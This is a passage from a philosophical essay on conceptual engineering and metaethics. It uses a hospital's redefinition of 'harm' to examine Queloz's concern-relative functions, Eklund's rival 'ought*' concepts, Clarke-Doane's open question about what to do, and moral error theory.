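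Bernard Williams answered by asking why people have a concept of liberty. He thought that at bottom they care about being able to do what they want without other people coercing them. The man with the field cares about this, and he still can't build his house. Williams argued that we cannot redirect such a concern "simply nominalistically, by redefining a word". If the man adopts Dworkin's definition, he will mind the obstruction as much as before, but he can no longer call it a loss of liberty. Williams also thought that a democracy needs the consent of people who lose political arguments, and that telling them to revise their definitions is hardly "prudent, or citizenly, or respectful of their experience".

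A defender of Dworkin could say that people mind only some kinds of obstruction. Hardly anyone thinks a burglar has lost something valuable when he meets a locked door, so perhaps people cared about rightful freedom all along. This is plausible for the burglar but much less so for the man with the field, who may agree that the law is fair and still regret the house. Queloz notes that Dworkin, too, sometimes connects political values with human concerns, so their disagreement may be partly about what those concerns are.

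The patient whose diagnosis leaked is in much the same position as the man with the field. The committee can tell him he has suffered no harm, but he will still mind that his brother knows.

Redefinition might eventually change what people care about, as the trainee's alarm about cake suggests. Queloz allows for this, observing that the interest in beauty developed differently among Babylonian painters than among the painters of Der Blaue Reiter, the German expressionist group. But the committee can't use such a change to justify the definition, because on Queloz's account a revised concept has to serve the concerns people had before the revision. Otherwise the committee could give any definition authority by drilling the staff until they cared about whatever it covered.

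### Why a concept's history does not settle the matter

Many philosophers who want revised concepts to stay useful say that revisions should preserve a concept's function. One way to identify a function is to look at history. The heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts, so pumping is its function. Mona Simion applies this idea to concepts. Roughly, a concept has the function of producing an effect if it produced that effect in the past, the effect was beneficial, and that benefit helps explain why people still have the concept.

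Queloz objects that this explains how we came to have the concept but doesn't show why we should want the effect to continue. J. L. Austin remarked that our words embody the distinctions "men have found worth drawing". A feminist critic such as Catharine MacKinnon would not conclude from this that we should fit our words more closely to men's purposes. If she learned that a concept had spread because it helped men to dominate women, she would have a reason to get rid of it.

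In a paper with Christoph Kelp, Simion also considers the function that a concept's designer intends it to have. The designer hopes that people will take up the concept because it has the intended effect, which will then become its function in the historical sense too. But a concept can spread for bad reasons. Suppose other hospitals copy the committee's definition because it keeps embarrassing incidents out of their annual reports. In twenty years, hiding those incidents might be the definition's historical function, and a nurse would have no more reason to follow it than she has today. Pointing out that the definition plays a part in some larger system, such as the hospital's accounts, doesn't help unless she has a reason to care about that system.

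### What a concept does for the people who use it

Queloz therefore defines a concept's function by reference to what its users care about now. A concept has a concern-relative function if and only if:

1. the people who use it now have a concern of a certain type;
2. in favourable circumstances, applying the concept has a certain effect; and
3. in favourable circumstances, that effect helps to satisfy the concern.

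The concept of fire is a simple example. People want to stay out of danger, which gives them a reason to have the concept. Smoke and heat then give them a reason to apply it, and the presence of a fire gives them a reason to leave. Someone running out of a burning building need only be thinking about the fire, not about her concern for her own safety. The definition can also guide the design of concepts that nobody has used yet, because an engineer can ask what would happen if people did use them.

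The engineer can then offer people an argument in three steps:

1. You have a certain concern.
2. You can satisfy it better by living by this concept, and responding to the reasons that come with it, than by trying to satisfy it without the concept.
3. So you have a pro tanto reason to live by the concept, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh.

The committee could make this argument about bed rest. The nurse wants her patients to recover, and she will get them out of bed sooner if she thinks about healthy days, so she has some reason to think about healthy days.

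That seems right, but it doesn't justify what the committee did. The second step compares using the new concept with doing without it, but the committee needed to compare replacing the old concept of harm and keeping both. The nurse could call the new quantity "healthy days lost", get everybody out of bed, and still use the old concept of harm when a relative asks her a question. To justify the replacement, the committee would have to show that her concerns would be better served overall if she gave up the old concept. This is unlikely, since she cares about her patients' privacy.

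On Queloz's account, a concept is authoritative for a person to the extent that it serves a concern she would endorse on reflection. So the new definition may have considerable authority for the hospital's statistician and very little for the nurse. Either of them could be mistaken about whether the definition serves her concerns, so its authority isn't a matter of opinion.

In the 2025 book, Queloz develops the account further. It is often unclear which concern a concept serves, and people with the same concern may need different concepts because their abilities or circumstances differ. Queloz therefore assesses concepts by what he calls conceptual needs, which depend on people's concerns, abilities and circumstances. For example, some people own goods that are easy to carry off, can't guard them all the time, and have no effective police or courts. They need a way to deter thieves, which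 a concept of honour can provide. If they see even a small theft as an affront to their honour, they will retaliate even when the goods aren't worth the trouble, and thieves who expect this will tend to leave them alone. The concept meets this need whether or not anyone is aware of it. If the courts improved, people would need the concept less, though they might keep up their feuds for generations.

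A recent criticism of conceptual engineering suggests that "harm" may be particularly difficult to redesign. In *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, van de Poel (2025) argues that conceptual engineers can design concepts with a definite function in one practice, but have difficulty with generic concepts such as freedom, responsibility and control, which people use for different purposes in many practices. In discussions of self-driving cars, for instance, the concept of control helps people reduce risk and assign responsibility, and philosophers have proposed a narrower concept of "meaningful human control" to do this better. Elsewhere in engineering, the concept of control serves other purposes. A generic concept therefore has no single function by which to judge a new design. Van de Poel adds that generic concepts raise larger problems of authority, and that changing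 them takes social and political efforts to alter a whole repertoire of concepts.

Harm seems to be generic in this sense, since doctors, judges and parents all use the concept for different purposes. This supports designing a narrow concept for the incident log and leaving "harm" unchanged. Queloz could reply that an engineer can consider and weigh all the concerns a concept serves. That may be possible in principle, but a hospital safety committee is probably not the right body to do it.

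### Conflict and oppression

Two groups may have concerns that call for different concepts, and so may one person at different times. Queloz doesn't think that a good set of concepts would remove every such conflict. The nurse cares about both the patient's recovery and his privacy, and these concerns may conflict if his brother could look after him better if he knew the diagnosis. She needs concepts that let her see what she would be giving up either way. If "harm" means only lost healthy days, nothing will seem to her to count against telling the brother.

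Groups that disagree may still share a concern to live together peacefully, and Queloz thinks this concern can give all of them a reason to use concepts suited to living with disagreement. Williams's broad concept of liberty is one such concept, since it lets the man with the field say what he has lost without accusing anybody of injustice.

Concerns that people have because someone has misled or oppressed them are harder to deal with. Queloz excludes concerns that rest on ignorance or easily corrected mistakes, those a person would reject given her other concerns, and those she would disown if she learned how she acquired them. This test is similar to Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, but Brandt allowed only facts and logic to count against a desire, while Queloz also lets the person draw on everything else she cares about.

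Queloz discusses a gay man in a violently homophobic society who, for his own safety, wants others to see him as a "real man". He isn't mistaken about the danger, and he needn't disown the concern once he sees where it comes from. So the concept of a real man has some authority for him, although living by it also frustrates his wish to be himself. He may respond by taking the concept seriously only when he is in danger, and not letting it affect how he sees himself. Many people in his position probably cope this way. But it isn't clear that he is then living by the concept. To stay safe, he has to know what other men expect of a real man and act accordingly. An ethnographer could also know what they expect, and neither of them would have to think that a man who cries in public has something to be ashamed of.

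The account has more trouble with someone whose upbringing has shaped nearly all her concerns. Imagine a wife whose parents taught her to put her husband's wishes first. She knows why they did it, and she approves. Her other concerns support this one, so reflection doesn't change it, and a concept of wifely obedience may serve that concern very well. Queloz goes no further than what people would themselves endorse on reflection, out of respect for their autonomy. The rest of us can still say, using our own concepts, that she is wrong to think as she does. But she may have little or no reason of the kind Queloz describes to think differently.

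### Reasons that people may be unable to recognise

Köhler and Veluwenkamp would say that she has such a reason whether or not she can be brought to see it. Their example of the community with the narrow concept of marriage is meant to show that conceptual engineering should be guided by good reasons full stop, rather than by what people could endorse on reflection. Because people's concerns can be bad, Köhler and Veluwenkamp think engineers should ask what reasons there are to adopt a concept, and treat why people care about adopting it as only a rough guide to those reasons.

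So they replace concern-relative functions with normative ones. A concept has the normative function of producing a certain effect if and only if:

1. applying the concept produces that effect in a relevant range of circumstances; and
2. its users have a normative reason to use the concept because it produces that effect.

The reason to have a concept may be moral, prudential, epistemic or aesthetic, but not one of mere etiquette. If a concept has several normative functions, the most important is the one that gives people the strongest reason to have the concept, and engineers should design mainly for that. Köhler and Veluwenkamp compare this to designing a knife. A knife's main function is to cut food, but that doesn't settle the whole design, because the knife should also be safe to hold and non-toxic. Similarly, a concept's function rarely gives people sufficient reason to adopt one particular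 version of it.

One might object that if we can't offer the resisting group a reason its members could accept, we can change their concept only by coercion or manipulation. Köhler and Veluwenkamp answer that a government doesn't have to justify each tax to every taxpayer on grounds he accepts, as long as it can justify its way of deciding on taxes. They think we might need fair procedures for introducing revised concepts too. In their view, it would still be better to give people reasons they can accept, but this isn't required.

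The comparison works for laws that use a concept, but less well for the concept itself. A government can collect a tax from someone who thinks it is unjust, and it can require a registrar who opposes the wider concept of marriage to marry two women. But marrying them doesn't make the registrar think of them as married, and a fair vote doesn't help him think of them that way.

Normative functions also seem unlikely to solve the authority problem. Suppose the nurse asks why she should live by the new concept of harm, and the committee replies that it has a normative function. By definition, this means that using the concept has some effect that gives her a reason to use it. She will want to know what the effect is and why it gives her a reason. If the committee then says that thinking about healthy days gets patients out of bed, and that they will be glad to be able to walk, it has answered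 her question, but it could have said this without mentioning normative functions. Calling the function normative presupposes the authority she was asking about, which a successful answer would have to establish.

Köhler and Veluwenkamp are fairly open about assuming that there are reasons to adopt concepts, that values explain those reasons, and that we can discover them by ordinary normative argument. Given these assumptions, they have a sensible view of what conceptual engineers should aim for. But they haven't given someone who doubts the assumptions any reason to accept them.

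Queloz's three-step argument also makes an assumption. It moves from a person's concern to her having a reason, which assumes that concerns of the right kind give people reasons. Köhler and Veluwenkamp point out that if people have reasons to adopt concepts only when this serves their existing motives, the two accounts will identify the same functions. They reject this view of reasons because some people have perverse motives. Much of their disagreement with Queloz may therefore depend on a version of Foot's question, whether someone who doesn't care can still have a reason, which neither definition of function answers. But the nurse does care about her patients, so she has less reason to doubt Queloz's assumption.

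### Usefulness and the wrong kind of reason

Suppose the concept of moral rightness serves our concerns because people who live by it trust one another more easily. This might seem the wrong kind of reason to take rightness seriously. Someone who keeps her promises only because it is useful to be trusted seems to have missed the point of keeping them.

Queloz replies that we can regard a concept as an instrument without regarding the things it applies to as instruments. The concept of rightness may be useful because people who have it don't calculate what they will gain. Besides, the concerns a concept serves needn't be selfish, and people may adopt a concept out of concern for fairness.

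Queloz also discusses an example about cruelty in the book. Suppose a man deliberately and needlessly made a woman suffer. That is one reason to judge that he was cruel to her. A reason to have the concept of cruelty is that it helps people reduce suffering. The man then offers to pay for a large campaign against cruelty, on condition that nobody regards what he did as cruel. Queloz answers that the act was still cruel, however much good the money might do, because the concept's usefulness bears on whether to have it, not on whether it applies to this act.

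Some utilitarians also distinguish between these two levels. They recommend whatever habits of thought have the best consequences, and hold that only consequences really matter. Such a utilitarian might find it hard to keep taking promises seriously, because she believes they don't matter in themselves. Queloz avoids this difficulty because he doesn't claim that the only real reasons are reasons for using a concept. In his view, reasons for using a concept get their force from the many things people already care about, and keeping promises may be one of them.

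These replies answer the charge that the account would make people calculating, but they don't show that something is a reason whenever we have a reason to treat it as one. A shepherd who needs the concept of honour to deter thieves may have excellent grounds for becoming the sort of person who thinks the theft of a goat calls for bloodshed, but it doesn't follow that the theft is a reason to kill anybody.

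The same thing could happen at the hospital. Suppose its insurer offers a discount, large enough to pay for two more nurses, if the staff sincerely come to think of harm as lost healthy days. The nurse cares about having enough colleagues, so by the three-step argument she has a pro tanto reason to live by the new concept. But the discount doesn't turn the lost hour into a strong reason to withhold the cake or remove her reason to keep the patient's secret.

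Queloz seems to accept much of this. According to the book, reasons for using a concept can strengthen or weaken our confidence in a way of thinking by helping us understand why it makes sense, but they don't directly justify particular actions. Queloz also denies that murder would be right if people had a different concept of it, and cites Abraham Lincoln's remark that a dog would still have four legs if people called its tail a leg. By the same reasoning, the nurse can judge that it would be wrong to pass on the diagnosis even in a hospital where everyone had adopted the new concept and was better off for it. But a nurse brought up on the new concept could say with equal conviction that her predecessors were wrong about the cake.

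To decide between them, it helps to ask why each concept is useful. The concept of fire is useful because fires are dangerous, and that danger is also the reason to leave the building. In the bed rest case, thinking about healthy days is useful for a similar reason, since needless bed rest weakens people. In the case of the insurer's discount, the new concept is useful for reasons that have nothing to do with the things it applies to. So unless a concept serves our concerns by drawing attention to things that matter, a successful three-step argument is not evidence that the old reasons carry over. To find out whether the concept does this, the nurse has to look at the cases and judge what gives her a reason. She can do that because the committee revised only "harm" and left her the concepts of a reason and of what she ought to do.

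## Whether we can ask which concept of "ought" to follow

The nurse can judge the new definition of harm by asking whether she ought to act on it. Suppose the committee now revises "ought" too, so that staff "ought" to do whatever gives their patients the most healthy days. If the patient's brother knew the diagnosis, he would take better care of the patient, who would then have a few more healthy days, so in the new sense the nurse ought to tell the brother. If she then asks whether she ought to do what she "ought" to do in the new sense, the answer is no if she is asking in the old sense, but obviously yes if she is asking in the new one.

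This needn't trouble her while she still has the old concept, because she can still ask her question in the old sense. By that standard, the committee has only attached a familiar word to a property that doesn't settle what she ought to do. But she can say this only because she learned the old concept first, and a nurse who had grown up with the new one could dismiss ours in the same way.

### A rival with the same role

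Matti Eklund's book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) concerns people who have never had our concept. Imagine a second hospital whose staff use the word "ought" much as ours do. When they conclude that they "ought" to do something, they generally do it, and they criticise colleagues who don't. Their concept has the same normative role as ours, but it ascribes a different property, that of causing patients to lose the fewest healthy days. Eklund calls such a concept ought*. Suppose a nurse there correctly concludes that she ought* to tell her patient's brother, while our nurse correctly concludes that she ought not to tell him.

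To rival "ought", a concept must pick out a different property and also have the role of "ought" by linguistic convention. Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, defines "ought+" so that you ought+ to do something if and only if you ought to do it and it isn't helping someone across the street on a Thursday. "Ought+" picks out a different property, but nobody who learned of it would become hesitant to help someone across the street on a Thursday. If some utilitarians coined a word for maximising happiness, and let it guide them because they all thought such acts were right, the word would have its role because of their opinion about rightness, which may be false, and not by linguistic convention.

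With these restrictions, Eklund's problem runs roughly as follows:

1. There can be a concept, ought*, with the same normative role as "ought" that ascribes a different property.
2. If so, it can be true that someone ought to do one thing and ought* to do another, when she can't do both.
3. Any question about which concept to follow uses our normative concepts, the rival ones, or only descriptive ones.
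4. If it uses ours, the answer favours ours, since we ought to do what we ought to do. If it uses the rival ones, the answer favours those, since we equally ought* to do what we ought* to do.
5. If it uses only descriptive concepts, it changes the subject. The nurse could learn which concept is older, or which one more people use, and still wonder which to follow.
6. So nobody can state a question that is about which concept to follow and doesn't favour one side from the start.

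Asking which concept we have most reason to follow doesn't help, because the staff across the river have most reason* to follow theirs. McPherson calls this an "alarming symmetry".

The fourth premise is slightly too strong, because a question that uses our concept isn't always trivial. Although it is a tautology that we ought to do what we ought to do, it isn't one that we ought to think in terms of "ought". Suppose our nurses take an hour to work out what they ought to do and often get it wrong, while the nurses across the river work out what they ought* to do in seconds. If the two concepts nearly always agree, our nurses might do what they ought to do more often by thinking in terms of ought*. Someone who wants to revise "ought" could therefore recommend the revision to us in our own terms. But ought* would then have only the authority of a good rule of thumb. When it conflicted with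 "ought" over something that mattered, such as the patient's secret, our nurse would have reason to go back to the slow method. So even when the question isn't trivial, we still judge the rival concept by our own standard, which is enough for the symmetry.

### Who needs one concept to be special

Many philosophers can accept all this without worry. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) defines a realist about normativity as someone who holds that normative sentences are true or false and that some are true whatever anyone thinks. Such a realist can say there is a fact about what the nurse ought to do, another about what she ought* to do, and nothing further to find out. Eklund calls this mere realism and is inclined to agree that the further question is illusory.

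An ardent realist also thinks that some actions are, in Eklund's admittedly impressionistic phrase, "favored from the point of view of reality". Drake's *Review of Matti Eklund, “Choosing Normative Concepts”* (2020) explains the attraction of this view with the book's character Bad Guy, who does bad things from bad desires. The ardent realist wants to say that he is getting something important objectively wrong. But if Bad Guy comes from across the river and she tells him that he ought not to do what he does, he can reply that he knows that, but that he ought* to do it. Both claims are true. A mere realist can accept this, but the ardent realist needs to explain why her claim counts for more.

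The book doesn't argue that she can't. As Drake points out, its main claims are conditional, and the most important is that ardent realism can be true only if rivals such as ought* are impossible. Eklund also mentions the view, which he calls "rather desperate", that one concept really is special although nobody can say or even think what makes it so.

### Whether the role fixes the property

The ardent realist can rule out rivals by denying the first premise. If every concept with the role of "ought" must ascribe the same property, then the staff across the river are using our concept and are wrong about the brother. R. M. Hare's moral theory gives an idea of how a role might determine which property a concept ascribes. Hare thought that moral judgements prescribe actions, apply universally and override other considerations, and he tried to derive a form of consequentialism from these features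 alone. If the derivation worked, anyone who made moral judgements would be committed to its conclusion.

One doubt about this strategy is that the leading theories of how normative words get their meaning rely on things besides the role. The Cornell realists, for example, appeal to whatever causally regulates people's use of a word, and that could differ between the two sides of the river. It is also hard to see how the fact that a word moves people to act could determine which property it refers to. Lau (2022), in *How to choose normative concepts*, thinks the most plausible help comes from reference magnetism, the theory that words tend to refer to the most natural properties available, those that mark real divisions in the world. But even Dunaway, who defends this theory for normative words, grants that several properties may be about equally good candidates.

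Even if the role does fix the property, people across the river might have a concept whose role differs slightly from that of "ought". Lau's example is a concept like blame that goes with a somewhat different pattern of feelings and behaviour. If its users act on different considerations from ours, we face the same problem again, which the book calls the embarrassment of riches. The role is also hard to specify. People use "ought" to make up their own minds, to give advice, to criticise and to justify blame, and philosophers disagree about which of these uses are essential. If the ardent realist includes only a few, it is hard to believe that they fix one property, but if she includes many, many neighbouring roles will differ in one of them.

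The book offers the ardent realist the reply that perhaps only one of these competing roles goes with a genuine normative property. Drake objects that this relies on what the book itself calls a "speculative metaphysical assumption". The ardent realist also needs the successful concept to be ours, not just one similar to ours.

Lau makes the more basic objection that having no alternatives wouldn't make our concept special. If a capricious god had made it impossible for us to use any concept in place of "ought", nobody would conclude that reality favours the actions we ought to perform. An ardent realist who appeals to evolution or human nature to explain why we could only have had this concept has to show that her explanation is more relevant than the god's whim.

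Spiller's thesis, *Understanding the Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026), attacks the first premise differently. Spiller argues that Eklund assumes a view about how to tell normative concepts apart, which Spiller calls the Fragility Assumption. On other views, which some philosophers hold, the supposed rivals are not alternatives to our concepts at all. Spiller claims only that nobody has to accept the assumption, so the argument puts the burden of proof on Eklund but does not show that ought* is impossible.

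### Whether one concept is privileged

An ardent realist could instead accept that rival concepts exist and explain what makes ours better. The feature that would make them better is usually called "privilege". Lau separates the theoretical question of which concepts have this feature from the practical question of which concepts we are to adopt, and an answer to one may not answer the other.

Trying to define privilege raises Eklund's problem again. If the privileged concepts are the ones we ought to use, ours are privileged, but the concepts across the river are privileged*. If they are the ones with some descriptive feature, the ardent realist has to explain why that feature should matter. Lau thinks the best hope is a definition like that of water as H₂O, which is informative but doesn't change the subject. Chemists could defend that definition because they already had samples of water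 and could split them by electrolysis. We have no samples of privilege and grasp it only through the normative concepts it would have to vindicate, so it is hard to see what would count as evidence for a definition.

Even if somebody found the right definition, the practical question could remain. Lau considers the view that a fact settles what someone will do only in light of her ends. For example, the fact that there is ice cream in the fridge settles what to do for someone who wants ice cream. On this view, the fact that "ought" is privileged would settle which concept to use only for people who wanted to use privileged concepts, and hardly anyone has ever wanted that. An ardent realist wouldn't like this result, because privilege would matter to us only because we happen to care about it. She could look for an aim that belongs to action as such, but philosophers have proposed at least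 half a dozen, including self-understanding and meeting challenges, and none has an obvious connection with privilege.

Lau concludes that ardent realism may "die a death by a thousand cuts", but isn't much alarmed, since every argument has to start somewhere. Someone who doubts that we should avoid cruelty may not share any premise we could use to persuade him. Lau therefore thinks we can reasonably keep believing that our concepts are privileged, even if we can't prove it to everyone, provided that they work well and don't have a disreputable origin. That seems a fair defence of our nurse's confidence. But a nurse across the river could say the same, at least if what counts as disreputable* differs to match.

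### The schmeasoners

Some philosophers would say that the problem is an illusion. T. M. Scanlon, in a 2014 book, holds that the standards of normative thinking settle questions about reasons and need no support from metaphysics. Such views are often called quietist. Sepielli's *Quietism and Counter-Normativity* describes quietists as holding that only ethically relevant considerations bear on which ethical views to accept. McPherson's *Against Quietist Normative Realism* argues that a quietist who is also a realist still has to explain the contrast between the correct normative system and its alternatives.

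In *What do you mean “This isn’t the question”?*, Enoch and McPherson (2016) raise the problem by describing two communities, the reasoners and the schmeasoners. Each has a well-developed practice of criticism and evaluation, but one appeals to reasons and the other to "schmeasons", and the two practices recommend quite different things. Scanlon called an earlier version of the problem "illusory" because he thought conclusions about schmeasons conflict with ours only if we take them as conclusions about reasons.

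Enoch and McPherson accept that the two communities may not be contradicting each other, but say that this misses the point, because something still seems wrong with the schmeasoners. They compare Scanlon to someone who is absorbed in one story and can't explain why it fits reality better than another. Each story's statements look better from inside that story. Their solution is a more committed realism, on which the reasoners are following the normative structure of reality and the schmeasoners are not. On this view, the schmeasoners are like people who have the concept "grue" instead of "green", where something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then.

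The comparison with "grue" is less helpful than it looks, because part of what is wrong with "grue" is that it leads to false predictions. Someone who infers from the emeralds examined so far that all emeralds are grue will expect those examined after the date to be blue, but they will be green. The schmeasoners needn't get any prediction wrong. Enoch and McPherson can say that a concept may fit the world badly even if its users never make a false prediction, and that may be true. But then we need to know why how well a concept fits the world is relevant to what anyone should do.

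Clarke-Doane argues that nothing could make naturalness relevant. If "natural" is a descriptive word, finding out which concept ascribes the more natural property doesn't help us decide what to do. In an example from Eklund's book, two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's favourite foods all happen to contain a particular chemical element. That community's word ascribes a more natural property, but nobody would infer that its members have better taste. If "natural" is itself a normative word, the other community's concepts will be natural*, meaning natural by that community's counterpart of our word, and we would still have to ask whether to follow the natural concepts or the natural* ones.

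### Knowing what one ought to do and deciding what to do

Clarke-Doane makes this argument in comments on *Good as Usual* (2025), in which Timothy Williamson holds that normative claims often express truths independent of anyone's mind, and that we know many of them. Clarke-Doane agrees and even calls such realism "cheap". The complaint is that knowing all these truths wouldn't settle what to do. Moore found an open question between what is pleasant and what is good, and Clarke-Doane finds one between what we ought to do and what to do:

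1. Suppose you know that you ought to kill one person to save five, in whatever sense of "ought" you like, including "all things considered".
2. Suppose you also know that you ought* not to kill the one.
3. You can know both of these things and still wonder whether to do what you ought to do or what you ought* to do.
4. So knowing what you ought to do doesn't settle what to do.

This "new open question argument" doesn't depend on how words get their meanings. Even if the role of "ought" guaranteed that everybody used it for the same property, that would only be a fact about language, and Clarke-Doane remarks that an "omniscient semanticist" couldn't tell you whether to kill the one. So the argument is meant to hold even if the ardent realist rules out rival concepts.

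A realist may reply that there is no gap to close, because to know what you ought to do is to have settled what to do. Allan Gibbard offers some support for this. If someone told you that she had worked out what she ought to do and, separately, what to do, Gibbard thinks you would need some ingenuity to find a distinction, as long as "ought" meant "ought all things considered". Clarke-Doane answers with a dilemma about the word "settle". If it stands for a factual relation between knowledge and action, then there is a rival relation, settling*, and we can wonder whether to settle the matter or settle* it. If calling the matter settled instead expresses a practical commitment, then it is the commitment rather than the knowledge that stops the regress.

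Gibbard could accept the second half of this dilemma, because he thinks that concluding you ought to do something amounts to forming a kind of intention. So the oddness of the remark may show that the two questions are the same without helping a realist, who needs "what ought I to do?" to be a question of fact.

### McGrath's two objections

Sarah McGrath replied to the argument in "Starry, Starry 'Right'" (2025), and Clarke-Doane answers two of her objections in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024). The first is that some facts plainly do settle a question of this kind, since facts about what will happen settle what to expect. If the nurse knows that the brother will arrive at six, she doesn't need a further fact about what she ought to expect. Other facts might settle what to do in the same way.

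Clarke-Doane denies that even this is an example. What will happen doesn't entail what we ought to expect, and a sufficiently reflective person can question any step from one to the other. In some systems of logic, for instance, "P" and "if P then Q" don't always guarantee "Q", because statements can be both true and false. Someone who knew about such a system could accept both premises and still wonder whether to infer the conclusion. But if facts about what will happen can't settle what to expect, then it seems to be no special problem for realism about ethics that normative facts can't settle what to do. The same gap would exist in every subject, and in most of them we accept it without difficulty.

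McGrath also objects that normative notions may have no rivals. Some philosophers think the same of consciousness, and hold that nothing could be merely conscious* in place of being conscious. Clarke-Doane replies that the argument doesn't need rivals, because we could still ask whether to consult normative facts at all. We might consult only ordinary facts, such as the fact that a child is drowning.

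McGrath is willing to accept that picture. She suggests that deliberation may begin with the underlying reasons and end with what to do, while normative theory explains why those are the things to do. Similarly, linguists write down rules of grammar without meaning to tell people how to talk. Clarke-Doane objects that ethics would then be no more practical than psychology or economics.

This may not be much of a loss for the nurse, who can think about her patient's request without asking what the word "ought" ascribes. But McGrath's picture still allows for the other hospital, where the nurse begins from a different list of considerations that includes healthy days but not the patient's request. If McGrath says that only our nurse begins from the real reasons, the other nurse can reply that only she begins from the real reasons*.

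### The question of what to do

The further question might not be about any fact. In *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, Risberg (2023) agrees that there are truths about what we ought to do, but holds that we answer the question of what to do by forming an intention. Risberg is therefore a cognitivist about "ought", taking judgements that contain it to be beliefs, but a non-cognitivist about what to do. On this view, the question remains when the nurse knows everything she ought and ought* to do, because she hasn't yet formed an intention.

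Risberg argues that the same question comes up in cases that involve no rival concepts, such as Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor choosing a drug for John's minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint but not completely cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. According to objective consequentialism, she ought to do whatever would in fact have the best results, so she ought to give him whichever of B and C is the cure. She could be certain of this theory and still not know what to do. Giving him A is the only sensible choice, even though she knows it isn't the best drug.

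Jackson concludes that the theory is wrong, and that Jill ought to maximise expected value, which takes account of how likely each result is. That seems a good answer to this case. But people can be unsure about the basic normative truths too, and then ask, "I don't know what I ought to do—now what ought I to do?" It's hard to say what their second "ought" means. Risberg finds similarly puzzling questions in conflicts between morality and prudence, and in what Christine Korsgaard calls the normative question. Risberg thinks the best explanation is that people who raise any of these questions are asking what to do.

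Someone who believes in several kinds of "ought" can explain some of these cases differently. Jill may know that she ought to do one thing given all the facts and another given her evidence, and both can be matters of fact. But Risberg's account has the advantage of explaining the whole group in the same way, including the case of the two hospitals, where adding another kind of "ought" would only add another rival concept.

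### What non-cognitivism can end

Clarke-Doane concludes more sweepingly that only non-cognitivists avoid the problem, and only if they identify the question of what we ought to do with the question of what to do and treat the latter as more basic. Eklund (2026) argues that expressivism, the most popular form of non-cognitivism about ethics today, offers no special way out. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the two mostly have different aims. Eklund asks whether expressivism could give the ardent realist what she wants, a reason to think that reality favours our side of the river.

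Expressivists hold that the meaning of a moral sentence comes from the attitude it expresses, not from a fact it represents. They can still say that cruelty would be wrong even if everybody approved of it, because saying so can express an attitude to cruelty in those circumstances. But this only lets them say what a mere realist says, and people across the river can likewise say that something would be wrong* even if everybody approved of it. Expressivists also sometimes point out that anyone who deliberates needs a concept to reach a final conclusion, which Gibbard calls the "last ought before action". Eklund grants that this may be so, but it doesn't follow that everyone's last "ought" ascribes the same property.

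Another suggestion relies on a minimal theory of truth, on which calling a sentence true expresses the same attitude as the sentence itself. If our nurse used both "ought" and "ought*" to express approval, she would call "I ought* to tell him" true only when she approved of telling him, which is also when she would say that she ought to. The conflict would disappear from her speech, but only because she was expressing one attitude with two words. The nurse across the river could do the same with the opposite result.

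Eklund also discusses Camil Golub, an expressivist who thinks we can defend our concepts by ordinary moral argument. Golub says that if the rival concepts really compete with ours, we can argue within ethics that our "ought"-claims are true and the other community's are false. Eklund asks what would make that so. It might be the way the world is or the nature of the role, but a realist can appeal to either as well.

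These arguments don't apply to Clarke-Doane, who isn't defending ardent realism. Eklund says so when distinguishing this use of expressivism from the one that Clarke-Doane and Risberg favour. Eklund and Clarke-Doane disagree instead about whether "what to do" could have a rival, a concept of what to do* that is related to "what to do" as ought* is to "ought". Clarke-Doane holds that such a rival is unintelligible because we can only do one thing. The nurse can believe both that she ought to keep quiet and that she ought* to speak, but she can't both keep quiet and speak.

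In 2020, Eklund replied that it seems "unprincipled" to raise the problem for every other normative notion and exempt this one. Whether the exemption is justified depends on what kind of mental state answers the question of what to do. If it is a decision to act, or directly entails one, then no rival notion can reopen the question once the nurse has decided. If it is anything less, she could judge that keeping quiet is what to do and that speaking is what to do*, and be as stuck as before. Suppose that judging what to do means committing oneself to preferring something. "Preference" is vague, and each way of making it precise would give a slightly different notion of what to do.

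Clarke-Doane says that settling what to do ends in "intention (or an intimately related attitude)", which leaves open whether the attitude is an intention. If it is, the premise looks safe. But Eklund objects that the view is then hard to distinguish from that of externalists about motivation, who already accept that people can conclude that they ought to do something without deciding to do it. Clarke-Doane insists that deliberation and motivation differ, since a weak-willed man may be strongly moved to do something after settling on not doing it. That is right about motivation, but it doesn't show that settling on something is more than deciding.

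Deciding to keep quiet ends the regress for the nurse, because it leaves her nothing to settle. But deciding by tossing a coin would end it just as surely. The person in McPherson's predicament, torn between helping and running off with the money, wanted to choose non-arbitrarily, and the nurse presumably does too. To explain what is wrong with tossing a coin, she has to mention something that counts in favour of keeping quiet, such as the patient's request. The nurse across the river doesn't think that request counts*, and nothing in the nature of decision shows that she is mistaken.

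## When the existing concept cannot say why we should care either

Sceptics about "ought" full stop doubt that the nurse's moral standard outranks every other standard, but they can allow that she morally ought to keep quiet. Moral error theorists deny even this. On their view, her thought that telling the brother would be wrong is an ordinary belief, which represents the act as having a property, wrongness, that no act has ever had. So her belief is false, as is everyone else's belief that some act is right or wrong.

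In *After Metaethics*, McPherson and Plunkett (2025) compare this view with a familiar kind of atheism, on which religious talk is about God but God does not exist. J. L. Mackie made the view well known in 1977, and Richard Joyce has been its most prominent defender since. Joyce imagines a murderer who wanted to kill, wanted to be caught, and regrets nothing. Nobody withdraws the judgement that he morally ought not to have killed. Joyce concludes that moral judgements ascribe requirements that give people reasons whatever they want. He thinks moral claims are false because they presuppose such reasons and there are none. Foot had similar doubts about these reasons, but she thought morality could do without them.

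Lenman (2023), in *Reasons for pretending and pretend reasons*, denies that moral claims presuppose anything of the kind. Lenman thinks that people who call the murder wrong are avowing a rule their community shares and demanding that others follow it, which makes sense even if the murderer doesn't care.

If error theorists are right, the old definition of "harm" never gave anyone moral reasons, so the committee discarded none when it redefined the word, and none could carry over to the new definition. The nurse may still have reasons of another kind. Joyce accepts that people have reasons to do what serves their own aims, and the nurse wants her patient to be able to trust her. But moral thinking also used to motivate her, and it isn't obvious that it still would once she thought it was all false.

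### Carrying on without the belief

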